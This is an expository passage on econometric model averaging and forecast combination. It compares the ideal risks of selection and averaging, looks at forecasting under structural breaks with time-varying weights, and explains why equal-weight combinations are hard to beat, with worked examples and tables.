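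Suppose the regressors are uncorrelated in the sample, each has a mean square of one, and they enter in order of importance. If regressor $j$ has coefficient $\theta_j$, its signal relative to the noise is $s_j=n\theta_j^2/\sigma^2$. The best single model includes it if $s_j$ exceeds one, and pays $\sigma^2$ in variance. Otherwise it omits the regressor and pays $s_j\sigma^2$ in bias. The best average multiplies the coefficient by $s_j/(1+s_j)$. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, write the two ideal risks for this case exactly. Apart from the first regressor, which every model includes, they are

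$$\text{selection: }\ \sigma^2\sum_j\min(s_j,1),\qquad\text{averaging: }\ \sigma^2\sum_j\frac{s_j}{1+s_j}.$$

A regressor with $s_j=1$ adds half as much risk to the average as it adds to the best single model. The reduction is 9 per cent at $s_j=10$ or $0.1$, and 1 per cent at $s_j=100$ or $0.01$. Averaging therefore helps most with regressors that are barely worth including, and it can never cut the ideal risk by more than half. Xu and Zhang prove this bound under more general conditions.

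Now let the squared coefficients fall as $\theta_j^2=j^{-2}$, with $\sigma^2=1$. The best single model has about $\sqrt n$ regressors. It pays $\sqrt n$ in variance and about the same in bias, because $\sum_{j>\sqrt n}n/j^2\approx\sqrt n$. The best average has a summed risk of

$$\sum_j\frac{n}{n+j^2}\approx\sqrt n\int_0^\infty\frac{dx}{1+x^2}=\frac\pi2\sqrt n .$$

The ratio of averaging to selection is $(\pi/2)/2\approx0.785$, and it does not move towards one as the sample grows.

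For $\theta_j^2=j^{-2\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above one half, a formula of Xu and Zhang gives the limit

$$\frac{2\alpha-1}{4\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\sin(\pi/2\alpha)}.$$

This ratio is 0.87 for $\alpha=0.6$, 0.83 for $\alpha=2$ and 0.91 for $\alpha=5$. It is lowest at $\alpha=1$, so averaging saves at most 21.5 per cent when coefficients fall at a steady polynomial rate.

If the coefficients fall exponentially, the ratio of the risks of selection and averaging tends to one, because only a few coefficients are ever close to the noise level while the number of strong ones keeps growing. With $\theta_j^2=e^{-j}$, the summed risks of selection and averaging are 7.4 and 6.4 for 1,000 observations, and 14.3 and 13.3 for a million. Averaging saves one unit of noise variance in both cases, or 14 per cent of selection's risk in the smaller sample and 7 per cent in the larger. The relative gain vanishes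 in the limit but can still be worthwhile at the sample sizes forecasters have.

The gain also vanishes when there are too few candidates. Xu and Zhang show that if even the largest candidate is much smaller than the best possible model, bias dominates, so the best average puts nearly all its weight on the largest candidate and has no real advantage over it.

Peng and Yang assume that all coefficients follow one pattern of decay. Cui and Yang replace that assumption with a condition on the share of the ideal selection risk that comes from coefficients near the noise level. The gain from averaging stays substantial if and only if that share does not vanish. With 100 regressors at $s_j=100$, another 100 at $s_j=1$ and 1,000 at $s_j=0.01$, the ideal risk is 210 for selection and 159 for averaging, a gain of 24 per cent. If only 10 regressors have $s_j=100$, the risks are 120 and 70, and the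 gain is 42 per cent. A very large number of weak regressors can also remove the gain, because both methods leave out most of the weak regressors' signal.

The order of the regressors also affects the comparison. Suppose one regressor has $s=2$ and another is useless. If the useful one comes first, the pair adds 1 to the risk of the best single model and two thirds to the risk of the best average. In the wrong order, it adds 2 and 1. Averaging then saves half instead of a third, but its own risk is 50% higher. Cui and Yang cover arbitrary orders by merging neighbouring regressors that are out of order into blocks and applying the same condition to the average signal of each block. They also estimate the gain from averaging from data, by comparing the lowest Mallows value among single models with the lowest among averages. If the errors are normal, they can give a confidence interval for the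 gain.

### A target worse than good selection

Peng and colleagues found that the conditions of the early theorems can rule out the models and weights that make averaging worthwhile. The table shows the consequences for $\theta_j^2=j^{-2}$, $\sigma^2=1$ and 10,000 observations. All the figures are ideal risks, calculated from the true coefficients.

| Forecast | Summed risk |
|---|---|
| Best single model (100 regressors) | 200 |
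| Best average of all nested models | 157 |
| Best average with weights in multiples of 1/2 | 173 |
| Best average with weights in multiples of 1/10 | 158 |
| Best average of the 21 smallest models | 486 |
| Equal weights on the 245 smallest models | 162 |
| Equal weights on the 1,000 smallest models | 354 |

Hansen's grid raises the lowest achievable risk by a proportion that more data do not reduce. The increase is 10 per cent when weights are restricted to multiples of one half, but 1 per cent when they are multiples of one tenth, so the restriction matters little in practice once the grid is fine.

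The condition of Wan and colleagues is much more harmful. In this example it requires the number of nested models to grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, which is 21.5 for 10,000 observations, while the best single model has 100 regressors. Any average of the 21 smallest models leaves out so much signal that its risk is more than twice that of the best single model. Under this condition, the estimation risk falls more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for good selection. Asymptotic optimality still holds, but only relative to a poor set of candidates. Zhang's weaker condition has the same consequence for nested models.

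The last two rows show that equal weights can come close to the oracle. The simple average of the 245 smallest models is only 3 per cent worse than the best average and clearly better than the best single model. But 245 is the best number of models for these coefficients, and the simple average of 1,000 models has more than twice the oracle's risk. A forecaster without a good rule for choosing the candidates has more reason to estimate the weights.

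Peng and colleagues confirmed the size of these effects in simulations with 30 to 1,000 observations, a known noise variance and two thirds as many regressors as observations. Their benchmark was Mallows averaging of all nested models with continuous weights. With coefficients falling as $1/j$, restricting the weights to multiples of one half raised the loss by 9 to 14 per cent. Keeping only as many models as the square root of the best model's size made the loss 1.6 times the benchmark with 30 observations and 3.7 times with 1,000. With very fast exponential decay, restricting the weights to multiples of one half gave a loss 10 per cent below the benchmark at 1,000 observations. The restricted and continuous weights have nearly the same ideal risk in that case, so having fewer weights to choose from helped.

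### What Mallows averaging can attain

Peng and colleagues then prove that for nested models neither restriction is necessary. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected loss with Mallows weights exceeds the smallest summed risk $R^*$ by at most

$$C\left(\sigma^2\psi+\sigma\sqrt{\psi R^*}\right),$$

plus a term for the error in the variance estimate. Here $C$ is a constant, and $\psi$ depends on the sizes of the models and on how the signal falls along the sequence. With all nested models and polynomial decay, $\psi$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^3$, while $R^*$ grows like a power of $n$. The ratio therefore tends to one with continuous weights and every nested model included.

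Nesting makes this possible because the cumulative weights can only rise along the sequence of models, which leaves far less room for overfitting than freely chosen weights on unrelated models. When the coefficients decay exponentially, the bound is too weak to prove optimality if every nested model is a candidate. Adding regressors in groups of slowly increasing size extends the proof to coefficients such as $\exp(-j^{0.4})$, but not to $\exp(-j)$.

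Even for polynomial decay, the proof gives little assurance at ordinary sample sizes. In the example with squared coefficients $j^{-2}$, $R^*$ is about $1.57\sqrt n$, and $(\log n)^3$ remains larger than that until $n$ is close to six million. Peng extends the result for grouped models to errors with only four finite moments and simulates samples of 100 to 12,800 observations with heavy-tailed errors. In these simulations, however, the ratio of actual to ideal risk fell gradually towards one for polynomial decay. For coefficients of $\exp(-\sqrt j)$, it stayed well above one even in the largest samples.

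These results depend on the regressors being in roughly the right order. As the section on candidate models explained, no method can match the best average of all subsets when the forecaster has no information about the order. Peng's later paper measures the shortfall for $p$ orthogonal regressors and normal errors, dividing a method's risk by the sum of $1/n$ and the risk of the best all-subset average. For any method, the worst-case ratio grows at least like $2\log p$ as $p$ increases, which is 13.8 for 1,000 regressors. Even when $p$ is fixed but sufficiently large, the worst-case ratio stays above one however much data there are.

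Peng also constructs an average that attains this limit. It combines $p$ models with one regressor each, lets every weight lie between 0 and 1, and replaces the Mallows penalty of $2\sigma^2$ per coefficient with $4\sigma^2\log p$. A regressor with t-ratio $t$ then gets a weight of $1-2\log p/t^2$, or zero if that is negative. With 20 regressors and a t-ratio of 3, the weight is 0.33, compared with 0.89 under the ordinary penalty. Dropping every regressor with a t-ratio below $\sqrt{2\log p}$ attains the same limit, so averaging has no advantage over selection on this worst-case measure when the order is unknown.

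### When one of the models is correct

If a candidate model with a fixed number of regressors, k, contains every relevant one, its summed risk is $\sigma^2k$ at any sample size. The smallest summed risk then cannot tend to infinity, and the noise in the criterion never becomes small relative to it. In the two-model example with four useless extra regressors, the Mallows risk is 1.27 times the oracle's with either a thousand or a million observations.

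*On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) covers nested models of which one is correct, at least one is too small and at least one is too large. If the model dimensions are fixed, Mallows averaging is not optimal in either loss or risk, because it keeps putting weight on models that are too large. A penalty of $\log n$ per coefficient removes that weight in large samples, which makes the method optimal in risk but still not in loss.

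The reason is that the benchmark allows weights that only someone who knew the estimation error could choose. Suppose the correct model has two uncorrelated regressors and the smaller model has only the first. In about half of all samples, the estimate of the second coefficient is too far from zero. A weight of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the smaller model would then shrink the estimate to exactly the true value and remove that part of the loss. In those samples, the best possible loss is on average half the loss of the correct model, so the correct model does not match the benchmark even in large samples.

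Fang and others found in 2023 that the $\log n$ penalty is optimal in loss, but they excluded very small positive weights on underfitted models. Hansen's grid also excludes them. Whether the method is optimal in loss therefore depends on weights too small to matter for the forecast, so risk is the more useful benchmark here.

If the size of the correct model grows with the sample, the smallest summed risk can tend to infinity again, and the standard theorems may apply. With a fixed correct model, optimality in risk under the $\log n$ penalty holds for coefficients that stay the same as the sample grows. This does not guarantee good forecasts when the coefficients are close to the noise level in the available sample. In the two-model example with $\lambda=6$, the heavier penalty did worse than the large model alone.

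## When the relationship changes over time

The in-sample loss in the optimality theorems is a guide to the next forecast only if the relationship between the outcome and its predictors stays the same. In economic data, that relationship often changes. *Time-varying model averaging* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2020) cites Stock and Watson's finding of substantial instability in 76 monthly US series, and work by Pesaran and Timmermann in which the estimated effect of dividend yields on stock returns has opposite signs before and after 1991.

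### A shift in one coefficient

Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations with a noise variance of 1, and a single regressor that is always plus or minus one. Its coefficient is 0.5 for the first 80 periods and zero from then on. She averages a model without regressors, which always forecasts zero, with a regression estimated on the whole sample. The estimated coefficient has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.01. With weight $w$ on the regression, the estimation risk is

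$$\text{over the sample: } 0.20-0.32w+0.17w^2,\qquad\text{for period 101: } 0.17w^2 .$$

If the noise variance is known, the Mallows criterion divided by $n$ has an expected value of one plus the first expression, so it is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the past. The first expression is lowest at $w=0.94$, where the MSFE appears to be 1.049. The true MSFE for period 101 at that weight is 1.151, and the best weight for that period is zero.

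Leave-one-out errors do not help, because 80 of the 100 omitted observations come from the old regime, as do most of the data used to predict them. A larger sample with the same proportion from the old regime does not help either. With 10,000 observations, of which the last 2,000 follow the shift, the average risk in the sample falls to 0.04, while the risk of the next forecast is 0.16. The weights are then close to optimal in the sense of the theorems, but they forecast badly.

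### Averaging a break and a no-break regression

One remedy is to add a model that allows for the shift. Hansen's break averaging, whose penalty came up earlier as an example of a nonstandard parameter count, combines two regressions with the same $q$ regressors. The first has one set of coefficients for the whole sample. The second has one set before a break date and another after it. To find the date, the forecaster tries every period except those near the ends of the sample and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The largest fall in squared residuals, divided by $s^2$, is Andrews's SupF statistic, the standard test for a break at an unknown date. The weight on the break regression is

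$$\hat w=1-\frac{\bar p}{\mathrm{SupF}},$$

or zero if SupF is below $\bar p$.

Searching for the break date fits extra noise, so $\bar p$ is larger than $q$, the number of coefficients the break adds. Hansen sets $\bar p$ midway between the correct values for no break and for a very large break. Without a break, the correct value is the mean of SupF, about 4 for one regressor. With a very large break, the date is clear from the data, so the correct value falls to $q$. When the search excludes the first and last 15 per cent of the sample, $\bar p$ is 2.49 for one regressor, 8.09 for five and 14.2 for ten. Searching more of the sample raises it, to 3.28 for one regressor if only 1 per cent is excluded at each end.

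With one regressor, Mallows selection picks the break regression when SupF exceeds 4.98, while a 5 per cent test detects a break only above 8.68. At a SupF of 6, selection therefore uses the break regression alone, the test leads to the regression without a break, and averaging gives the break regression a weight of 0.59.

In the example, the statistic at the true break date averages 5, which gives the break regression a weight of 0.50. Ignoring error in the estimated date, the forecast for period 101 then has an estimation risk of 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the no-break regression and 0.05 for the break regression. A weight of 0.8 minimizes this risk, at 0.042, and also minimizes the average error over the sample. Both errors depend on the weight only through the error in the estimated size of the shift. Past fit is therefore again a sound guide to the next forecast with this pair of models,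 provided the date is roughly right and the latest regime continues.

Hansen compares the methods by their maximum regret, here the largest gap between a method's risk and that of the best possible average of the two regressions. The risk is the squared error in the estimated size of the break, multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$, for a single abrupt break:

| Method | 1 regressor | 5 regressors | 10 regressors |
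|---|---|---|---|
| Break regression | 21.1 | 60.2 | 99.4 |
| 5 per cent test | 17.6 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| Mallows selection | 9.9 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| Mallows averaging | 5.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

The break regression does worst when there is no break, because it picks the date at which noise looks most like one. Testing for a break does worst when the break is moderate, because the test often misses it. Averaging does about as well when the coefficients change smoothly as when they jump, even though the break regression is misspecified for smooth changes.

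These figures measure how well each method estimates the break, not how well it forecasts. In the 2007 draft, Hansen also computed the error in the post-break coefficient for one regressor, which corresponds to the MSFE in that setting. The break regression did well when the break came late in the sample and badly when it came early, and the test-based method did the reverse. This makes sense because after an early break, most of the sample belongs to the current regime, so ignoring the break adds little error. Averaging was less sensitive to the break date than either method and had low regret.

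### Rolling and expanding windows

A forecaster can also drop old data without modelling the break. An expanding window uses all observations up to the forecast date, and a rolling window uses only the most recent $R$. In the example, let the coefficient shift by $\delta$ twenty periods before the forecast. For $R$ of at least 20, the risk of the regression forecast is

$$\delta^2\left(\frac{R-20}{R}\right)^2+\frac1R .$$

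The first term is squared bias from the old regime, and the second is variance. The method in the last row of the table uses all observations but sets the old regime's share to minimise the risk.

| Data used | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.2$ | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 observations | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Last 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Last 40 | 0.088 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| All 100 | 0.170 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
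| All 100, old regime given its best share | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

For the large shift, a window of 20 cuts the risk by more than two thirds. For the small shift, using the whole sample gives a lower risk than using only the 20 unbiased observations. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) proposed extending the window back past the break until the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, extend the idea to weighted least squares, giving each interval between breaks its own weight, and report smaller forecast errors in simulations.

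The best share depends on $\delta$, which is hard to estimate when the break is recent. With 20 observations after the break and 80 before, the standard error of the estimated shift is 0.25, so a shift of 0.2 is indistinguishable from none, and a shift of 0.5 is only two standard errors from zero. The break date is also uncertain, and Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, propose averaging forecasts over sub-samples that start at the dates in a confidence set for the break.

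Evidence on inflation suggests that shorter windows are not enough. Hall, Tavlas and Wang (2023) tried a range of moving windows for the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom and found no clear benefit, but combining forecasts with time-varying weights improved accuracy substantially.

### Weights that change over time

Time-varying weights date back to the start of the forecast-combination literature. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (2020) notes that Bates and Granger proposed estimating weights from a rolling window or with exponentially discounted errors. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Diebold and Pauly (1987) used rolling weighted least squares in the Granger–Ramanathan regression, and also let the weights be polynomials in time or vary at random. In Diebold and Pauly's numerical examples with breaks, time-varying weights forecast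 substantially better than constant ones.

Local leave-out criteria do the same for models estimated on the full sample. To forecast from period $n$, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a bandwidth $r$, a share of the sample. Observations less than $nr$ periods from a given date get the weight $\kappa(u)=0.75(1-u^2)$, where $u$ is the distance divided by $nr$. All others get zero.
2. For every period $s$, estimate each model by least squares with observations weighted by their distance from $s$. Leave out period $s$ or, for forecasts $h$ periods ahead, every observation fewer than $h$ periods away, as in CVAh. Use the coefficients to predict $y_s$.
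3. Find the weights on the unit simplex that minimise
$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}\kappa\!\left(\frac{s-n}{nr}\right)\Big(y_s-\sum_{m=1}^{M}w(m)\,\tilde y_s(m)\Big)^2 .$$
4. Estimate each model with observations weighted by their distance from $n$, and combine the resulting forecasts with these weights.

The forecaster repeats the procedure in the next period, so both the coefficients and the combination weights change over time. Step 3 is still a quadratic programme. When she leaves out only one observation, a version of the leverage shortcut still works.

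Sun and colleagues introduced the method with leave-one-out errors. In *Time-varying forecast combination for factor-augmented regressions with smooth structural changes*, Chen, Hong and Li (2024) use local leave-h-out errors for regressions on estimated factors. In *Time-Varying Complete Subset Averaging in a Data-Rich Environment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the local leave-h-out criterion to complete subset averaging, which takes the simple average of all models with a given number of regressors, for example the 120 models with 3 out of 10. Only that number has to be estimated, and the criterion picks it anew at each date. When there are many predictors, they first reduce them to a few factors. They apply the method to the equity premium and inflation.

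### The cost of a shorter sample

At the end of the sample, the weights in step 1 give coefficient estimates about as variable as those from $0.83\,nr$ equally weighted observations. With $n=100$ and $r=0.3$, that is 25 observations. In the example where the coefficient shifts from 0.5 to zero, the weighted regression's risk is about 0.046, against 0.17 with equal weights on the full sample. If the coefficient had never changed, the weighted regression's risk would be 0.04, against 0.01 with equal weights.

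Local estimation also makes the combination weights less accurate. In the earlier example, the two models differ by four regressors and the missed signal is $\lambda=6$ in 100 observations. A bandwidth of 0.4 reduces the effective sample to a third. The signal is proportional to the sample, so it falls to $\lambda=2$, while each coefficient still fits as much noise as before. The loss from using Mallows weights instead of oracle weights roughly doubles, from 0.009 to 0.018 per forecast. Including the loss from less precise coefficients, the MSFE rises from 1.053 to 1.118. Local estimation improves the forecasts only if drift would add more than this increase to the error of full-sample estimates.

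Local estimates are also weakest at the end of the sample, where forecasts are made. When a coefficient moves steadily, observations on both sides of a date in the middle of the sample offset each other, but at the end all the observations come from earlier dates. If a coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the sample, a bandwidth of 0.3 gives an estimate of about 0.89 at the end. Sun and colleagues therefore need a narrower bandwidth near the ends of the sample to prove that the averaged coefficients converge at the usual rate for the effective sample size.

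Choosing the bandwidth from the data only partly solves the problem. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* uses cross-validation, and the chosen bandwidth approaches the one with the lowest error averaged over the whole sample. But the best bandwidth for the latest period may be quite different if the last break was recent.

Another response to the noise is to add a penalty. Sun, Hong and colleagues (2023) penalise time-varying weights to prevent overfitting and to set some of them to zero. Sun, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Model Averaging for Time–Varying Vector Autoregressions*, minimise locally weighted squared residuals plus a penalty on the number of lags, which avoids leaving out observations. Their weights approach the best ones at a rate set mainly by the effective sample size, not by $n$. The optimality theorem allows few models. In the case they work out, the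 number can grow only like $n^{1/20}$, or by about a quarter when the sample grows a hundredfold.

### Simulations and stock returns

Sun and colleagues simulated samples of 50 to 200 observations and averaged 11 to 18 nested models. The coefficients followed one of five patterns, including a smooth rise, a doubling 30 per cent of the way through the sample, and a cycle. Local jackknife averaging had the lowest risk in most settings. MMA and JMA with constant coefficients were sometimes slightly better with 50 observations and weak regressors, where local estimation adds the most error. Some results were sensitive to the bandwidth.

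The simulations do not separate the effects of time-varying weights and time-varying coefficients, since no competitor combined local coefficients with constant jackknife weights. The risk also covers every period in the sample, whereas a forecaster cares about the period after it. Sun, Hong and Cai (2025) point out in *State-Varying Model Averaging Prediction* that the optimality theorems have the same limitation. They instead prove optimality for the out-of-sample risk, with weights that depend on an observed state, such as the phase of the business cycle, rather than on the date. A forecaster in a recession can then learn from earlier recessions, however long ago they were. Their proof assumes stationary data, so it covers relationships that change with the state but not a permanent break.

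Sun and colleagues also forecast quarterly excess returns on the S&P 500 with 14 nested models. Their data start in 1947, and all the forecast periods end in 2005. The table gives the percentage by which each method's squared error was below that of the historical average return.

| Forecasts begin in | Local jackknife averaging | JMA | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| 1976 | 3.7 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
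| 1985 | −18.3 | −25.9 | −28.3 |
| 1994 | −21.8 | −22.1 | −21.6 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 6.9 | −2.1 |

Local averaging was the best of seven methods for 7 of the 13 starting dates tested, and those 7 dates all fell between 1967 and 1985. The forecast periods overlap heavily, so the seven results are not independent. For every starting date from 1982 to 1997, all seven methods did worse than the historical average. The bandwidth, $2.34n^{-1/5}$, covers 97 per cent of the sample with 80 observations and 79 per cent with 224, so the averaging is hardly local. It gives old data somewhat less weight rather than discarding them.

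## Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights need no data, unlike the weights that all these methods estimate. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast growth from quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable and on average did worse than an autoregression. Combinations often beat the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson called the repeated success of simple combinations over adaptive ones the forecast combination puzzle.

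Clemen's 1989 review reported the same pattern, and it has persisted. According to Wang and colleagues, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition. The pattern is puzzling because estimation can always choose equal weights, so with enough stable data, estimated weights should do at least as well.

### The price of an estimated weight

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of two unbiased forecasts, independent over time, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. With weight $w$ on the first forecast, the combined error is $we_1+(1-w)e_2$. At the best weight $w^*$ this error is uncorrelated with $e_1-e_2$, since otherwise a small change in the weight would reduce its variance. Using $w$ instead of $w^*$ adds $(w-w^*)(e_1-e_2)$ to the error, so

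$$\mathrm{MSFE}(w)=V^*+(w-w^*)^2D,\qquad D=\mathrm{var}(e_1-e_2)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12},$$

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}}{D},\qquad V^*=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}^2}{D}.$$

Estimating the weight from $T$ past pairs of errors therefore raises the expected squared forecast error by $E(\hat w-w^*)^2D$. The least-squares estimate is the slope in a regression of $e_2$ on $e_2-e_1$. The regression's residual variance is $V^*$, so the variance of the slope is about $V^*/(TD)$. Multiplying by $D$ gives an increase of about $V^*/T$.

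Suppose the error variances are 1 and 1.44 and the covariance is 0.6. Then $D=1.24$, the best weight on the first forecast is $0.84/1.24=0.677$, and the best MSFE is $1.08/1.24=0.871$. Equal weights give $3.64/4=0.910$. Better weights can lower the MSFE by at most 0.039, but estimating them from $T$ past forecasts adds about $0.871/T$. Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only after about 22 past forecasts. At that point the standard error of the weight is 0.18, the same as the distance from 0.677 to one half. If the errors are normal, the exact increase from estimation is $0.871/(T-2)$, which raises the threshold to 24.

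With $m$ forecasts there are $m-1$ free weights, and estimating them raises the MSFE by about $(m-1)V^*/T$, where $V^*$ is the MSFE at the optimal weights and $T$ is the number of past periods. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, treat this increase as the best case for least squares. With seven forecasts and 100 past periods, it is 6 per cent of $V^*$.

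### Ignoring the covariance

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this sampling error. They support the explanation with a small Monte Carlo study and a large-sample approximation to the variance of the estimated weight. When the best weight is exactly one half, the estimated combination has a higher MSFE than the equal-weight combination, by approximately the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts.

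They also backed the common advice to leave covariances out and base the weights on past squared errors alone, as in the Bates–Granger scheme. In the example, that rule gives a weight of $1.44/2.44=0.59$, which is biased but much less variable. The table shows the approximate MSFE if the errors are normal.

| Past forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated best weight | Estimated weight ignoring the covariance |
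|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.892 |
| 40 | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| 200 | 0.910 | 0.875 | 0.882 |

Ignoring the covariance is the better choice until the forecaster has roughly 70 past errors.

Smith and Wallis also re-examined an earlier study in which Stock and Watson forecast the 2001 US recession, and concluded that the puzzle there rested on a gain with "no practical significance". Their account has two main limits. The case in which averaging must win assumes the best weight is one half, and they do not consider the error in the coefficients of the forecasting models.

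Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, treat the weight as random from the start. If the weight is correlated with the gap between the forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the combination is biased by $\mathrm{cov}(\hat w,y_1-y_2)$, even when both forecasts are unbiased. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the bias disappears and the variance rises by $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(y_1-y_2)$. The best combination with a random weight can then be worse than equal weights, or even than one of the original forecasts. In general, skewness in the joint distribution of weights and forecasts also changes which average weight is best.

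Their simulation closely follows a design by Smith and Wallis. An AR(2) process with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ generates 30 observations. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other uses only the value before it. Both use their true coefficients, so all the estimation error comes from the estimated weight. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error over a million replications.

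| $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Equal weights | Estimated best weight | Estimated weight ignoring the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.067 | 1.034 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.269 | 1.224 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.464 | 1.464 | 1.441 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.284 | 2.320 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.077 | 1.049 | 1.068 |

When the two coefficients are equal, the lags are equally informative and the best weight is one half. Estimating the weight then raised the variance by 3 to 4 per cent in every setting. The simple formula gives a similar figure of $1/28$, or 3.6 per cent, because 30 observations give 28 pairs of past errors. When one lag was much more informative, estimated weights beat equal weights by up to 15 per cent. The bias was negligible throughout, so the variance of the weight accounts for almost all of the loss in this design.

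Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that the variance of an estimated weight grows sharply when the forecasts are highly correlated. With 40 past forecasts and equal error variances, the standard error of the weight is 0.08 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.49 if their correlation is 0.95. But in the second case the forecasts are nearly the same, so a bad weight does little damage. In both cases, estimating the weight adds $V^*/T$ to the MSFE, or 2.5 per cent of the lowest attainable MSFE.

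### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain over equal weights is small. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examines the size of that gain. He shows that equal weights are optimal, so that there is no gain, if and only if every row of the covariance matrix of the errors has the same sum. The forecasts need not be interchangeable. With four forecasts of equal variance, the condition holds if each one has error correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 with the other three, in any order. The gain is small near any such matrix, and such matrices are common.

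He then asks how large the gain can get in realistic cases, assuming equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. Under these assumptions, equal weights raise the MSFE by at most 11 per cent with three forecasts and 25 per cent with four. With three, the extreme case has two uncorrelated errors and a third whose correlation with each is 0.5. The best combination averages the first two forecasts and drops the third, for an MSFE of 0.5 against $5/9$ for the average of all three. If the first two errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, and dropping the third forecast is still best, the increase from equal weights falls to under 5 per cent. By the formula, the forecaster would then need more than 40 past forecasts to benefit from estimating the two free weights.

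Elliott based the restrictions on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey of economic forecasts. For real GDP growth, only one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters had negatively correlated errors, and most pairs had similar error variances. He also formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The simple average had a lower error than the estimated weights in 64 per cent of the groups. The groups share many members and periods, so they are far from independent, and some records covered only 15 quarters.

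Elliott and Liao's revision separates the shock that nobody could have forecast from the forecasters' own errors. The shock enters every forecast error equally, so no weights that sum to one can reduce it. It doesn't change the possible gain, but it makes the weights harder to estimate. In the two-forecast example, adding a common shock with variance 1 leaves the best weight at 0.677 and the gain at 0.039. The loss from estimation error rises from $0.871/T$ to $1.871/T$, which moves the break-even point from 22 past forecasts to 48.

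They also drew correlation matrices at random under the same restrictions, with a common shock as variable as each forecaster's own error. The great majority of the gains were below 5 per cent. For seven forecasts, nearly all were smaller than the loss in accuracy from estimating the weights from 100 periods, and about 90 per cent were smaller than the loss with 200. The random draws do not show how often such matrices occur in practice, and the survey may favour averaging because poor forecasters tend to drop out of it. Elliott's bounds also grow quickly with the number of forecasts. With ten, the optimal weights can cut the MSFE by half if the pool contains a few distinct forecasts and many near-copies of one other.

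In these extreme cases, the best combination is a simple average of some of the forecasts. Elliott therefore proposes averaging every subset of the forecasts and using the average with the smallest past errors. This method was the worst of three in 12 per cent of the survey groups, compared with 29 per cent for the average of all the forecasts and 59 per cent for estimated weights.

### Several causes at once

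Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, accept estimation error as one cause of the puzzle and add others, including a mismatch between the method and the aim. When one forecast is already about as good as any combination, the forecaster should try only to match it, which they call combining for adaptation. When the forecasts contain different information, a good combination can beat them all, and they call pursuing that aim combining for improvement.

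Two simulated cases illustrate the distinction. In the first, a single regressor drives the outcome. One forecast uses it and the other is the historical mean. If signal and noise both have variance 1, the first forecast has an MSFE of 1 in large samples and the simple average has 1.25. In the second case, the outcome is the sum of two independent regressors and noise, and each forecast uses a different regressor. With all variances equal to 1, each forecast has an MSFE of 2 and their average has 1.5. Regression weights that need not sum to one can lower the MSFE to 1.

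Qian and colleagues used 60 observations to fit the models and the next 40 to combine and evaluate the forecasts. Regression weights did worse than the average in both cases when the signal was weak. AFTER, a method that aims to match the best single forecast, did about as well as the average or better in the first case but worse in the second.

The error added by estimating weights depends on the aim. Yang proved in 2004, without assuming unbiased forecasts or stationary errors, that trying to match the best of $K$ forecasts over $T$ periods adds error of order $\log K/T$. Trying to match the best weighted average adds error of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ exceeds $K^2$. For ten forecasts and 200 periods, these expressions are 0.012 and 0.152, ignoring constants.

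Equal weights are also hard to beat because the process being forecast can change over time. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, argue that averaging may beat estimated weights when the process is subject to shifts and every model is misspecified. Qian and colleagues simulated 150 periods of an autoregression with two breaks. Three weighting schemes estimated on the whole record did 0.5 to 4.7 per cent worse than the equal-weight average. When the weights were estimated on only the last 20 periods, AFTER did 5 per cent better than the average, but regression weights, which need more data, did 64 per cent worse.

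They also suspect publication bias, because researchers have less reason to report a simple average that did poorly. They do not measure this bias, which would be hard to do.

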